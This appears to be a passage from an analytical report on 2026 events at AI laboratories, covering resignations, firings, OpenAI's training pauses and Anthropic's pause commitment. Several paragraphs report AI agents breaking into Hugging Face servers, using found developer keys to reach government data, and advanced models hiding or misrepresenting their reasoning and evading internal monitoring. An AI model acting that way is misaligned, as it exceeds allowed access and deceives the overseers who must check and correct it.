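Figures on movement between laboratories fit the idea that reputation helps them attract and keep staff. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. But Anthropic was also growing fast, so it had many jobs to fill, and its shares were rising in value. The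 figures also predate the change to Anthropic's pause commitment. A fall in Anthropic's retention after February 2026, without a fall at OpenAI, would be much better evidence that staff had punished the company. No public data seem to allow the comparison.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build the technology because they believed others would be less responsible.

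Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning systems much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. On their account, Anthropic's leaders already know about the danger protesters warn of, but continue because of commercial pressure and fear of what competitors would do.

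Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Public attention surged in the following days and grew when chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026). There was no comparable boycott. Customers angry with OpenAI in March could switch to Claude, but Coxon had accused both companies, so switching between them would have made no sense. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, but Coxon resigned in the last month of that quarter, and use of the Claude app had already been falling in August.

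A much larger group of employees had spoken out in July, though not against their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 people at leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement did not commit any company to anything. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the laboratory Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government acted.

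Companies and employees can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone even if none of them wants to stop alone. But asking the government for help puts little pressure on an employer, especially if the government declines. In September, President Trump and China's president agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

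A month after Coxon left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

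OpenAI didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the dismissals. A laboratory has legitimate secrets, and an employee who passes them on can do harm even with good intentions. But the researchers also said that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, OpenAI has, intentionally or not, weakened one of the few ways news of a broken safety promise could get out.

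### Did protest cause OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI halted some of its work several times in 2026. The order of events suggests that fear of the public or of its own staff was not the main cause.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test | Paused some evaluations |
| Late July | More than 1,100 AI employees asked the US government for help with slowing down | No pause attributed to this alone |
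| August | Early tests suggested that the coming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| Early September | Coxon resigned | No new pause reported for almost two weeks |
| Late September | A research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on government websites | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |

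OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra tests as the company's reasons for slowing down in August. Astra's results mattered because the Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for a model with critical cyber capabilities. By that account, the framework worked as intended. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework at the same time. Whether the rewrite strengthened or loosened the rules matters more for the next dangerous model than the pause does.

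Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced its September pause in training hours after disclosing incidents involving its agents on government websites. In one case, agents used developer keys they had found to reach Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the start of the pause to 20 September, five days before the disclosure. If that date is right, OpenAI paused training before the public could react to the news.

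Protest may still have contributed. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause "partly in response" to growing concern, including the employees' statement. Lawmakers were also pressing the laboratories to slow down. The incidents had alarmed many employees, so managers who responded to an incident were also responding to their staff. Still, Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience without producing a prompt pause, while each pause came soon after a failure or a worrying test.

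OpenAI had good reasons to stop after such a failure even if nobody protested. Its agents had broken into another firm's computers, and it may simply have wanted to prevent a worse attack, which could bring lawsuits or criminal investigations. On this evidence, OpenAI's own incidents were the main cause of the pauses, and public and staff concern probably made the pauses easier to justify.

It is hard to say how much the pauses disrupted OpenAI's work. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said a new model would still come out soon and that the delay would affect later ones. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. But it also took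 on a lasting demand for computing power, estimating that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much as the work it monitored.

Any pressure from investors ran the other way. 刘 relays reports that some were disappointed with OpenAI's growth that August. Its quarterly revenue had risen 18 percent, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. There is no sign that investors objected to the pause itself. A two-week delay is small, and a serious accident could cost them much more.

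Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that a safety pause could be marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not check this in August. They learned a little more in October, when METR reported on three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. METR found several ways for an AI agent to avoid monitoring, and training runs that nobody was monitoring. This supports OpenAI's claim that it had a real problem to fix. In the same month, the company announced that it would end internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). That rule should last longer than a two-week pause, though outsiders will again depend on OpenAI or its evaluators to learn whether the company follows it.

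### The share sale and the models not for sale

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment eventually brought an organised protest. On 18 November, nearly nine months later, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and numbered more than 1,000 within a week.

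The statement was cleverly timed, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and its reputation for safety was part of what it offered. But signing required little, and the statement didn't stop the sale. Someone who bought the shares might have agreed with the statement and still expected the company to make money. To find out whether it lowered the price, an analyst would have to compare what investors were willing to pay just before and just after it appeared, but investors had plenty of other news to consider that week.

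On 24 November, after the company had gone public, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both laboratories no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The article relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people checking them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

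OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". This is weaker than the promise it dropped in February, because Anthropic now decides each time whether to stop. But Anthropic also said that it had already acted, by delaying the early training of a recent model to improve security.

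Both companies are debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but as Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would also make customers even less able to discipline the company, because they can't refuse to buy a model that isn't for sale and may not know it exists. Employees would still know, but if the model can do much of their research, the company has less to lose when they leave.

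Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had urged it to keep its promise to let independent monitors work inside the company. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.
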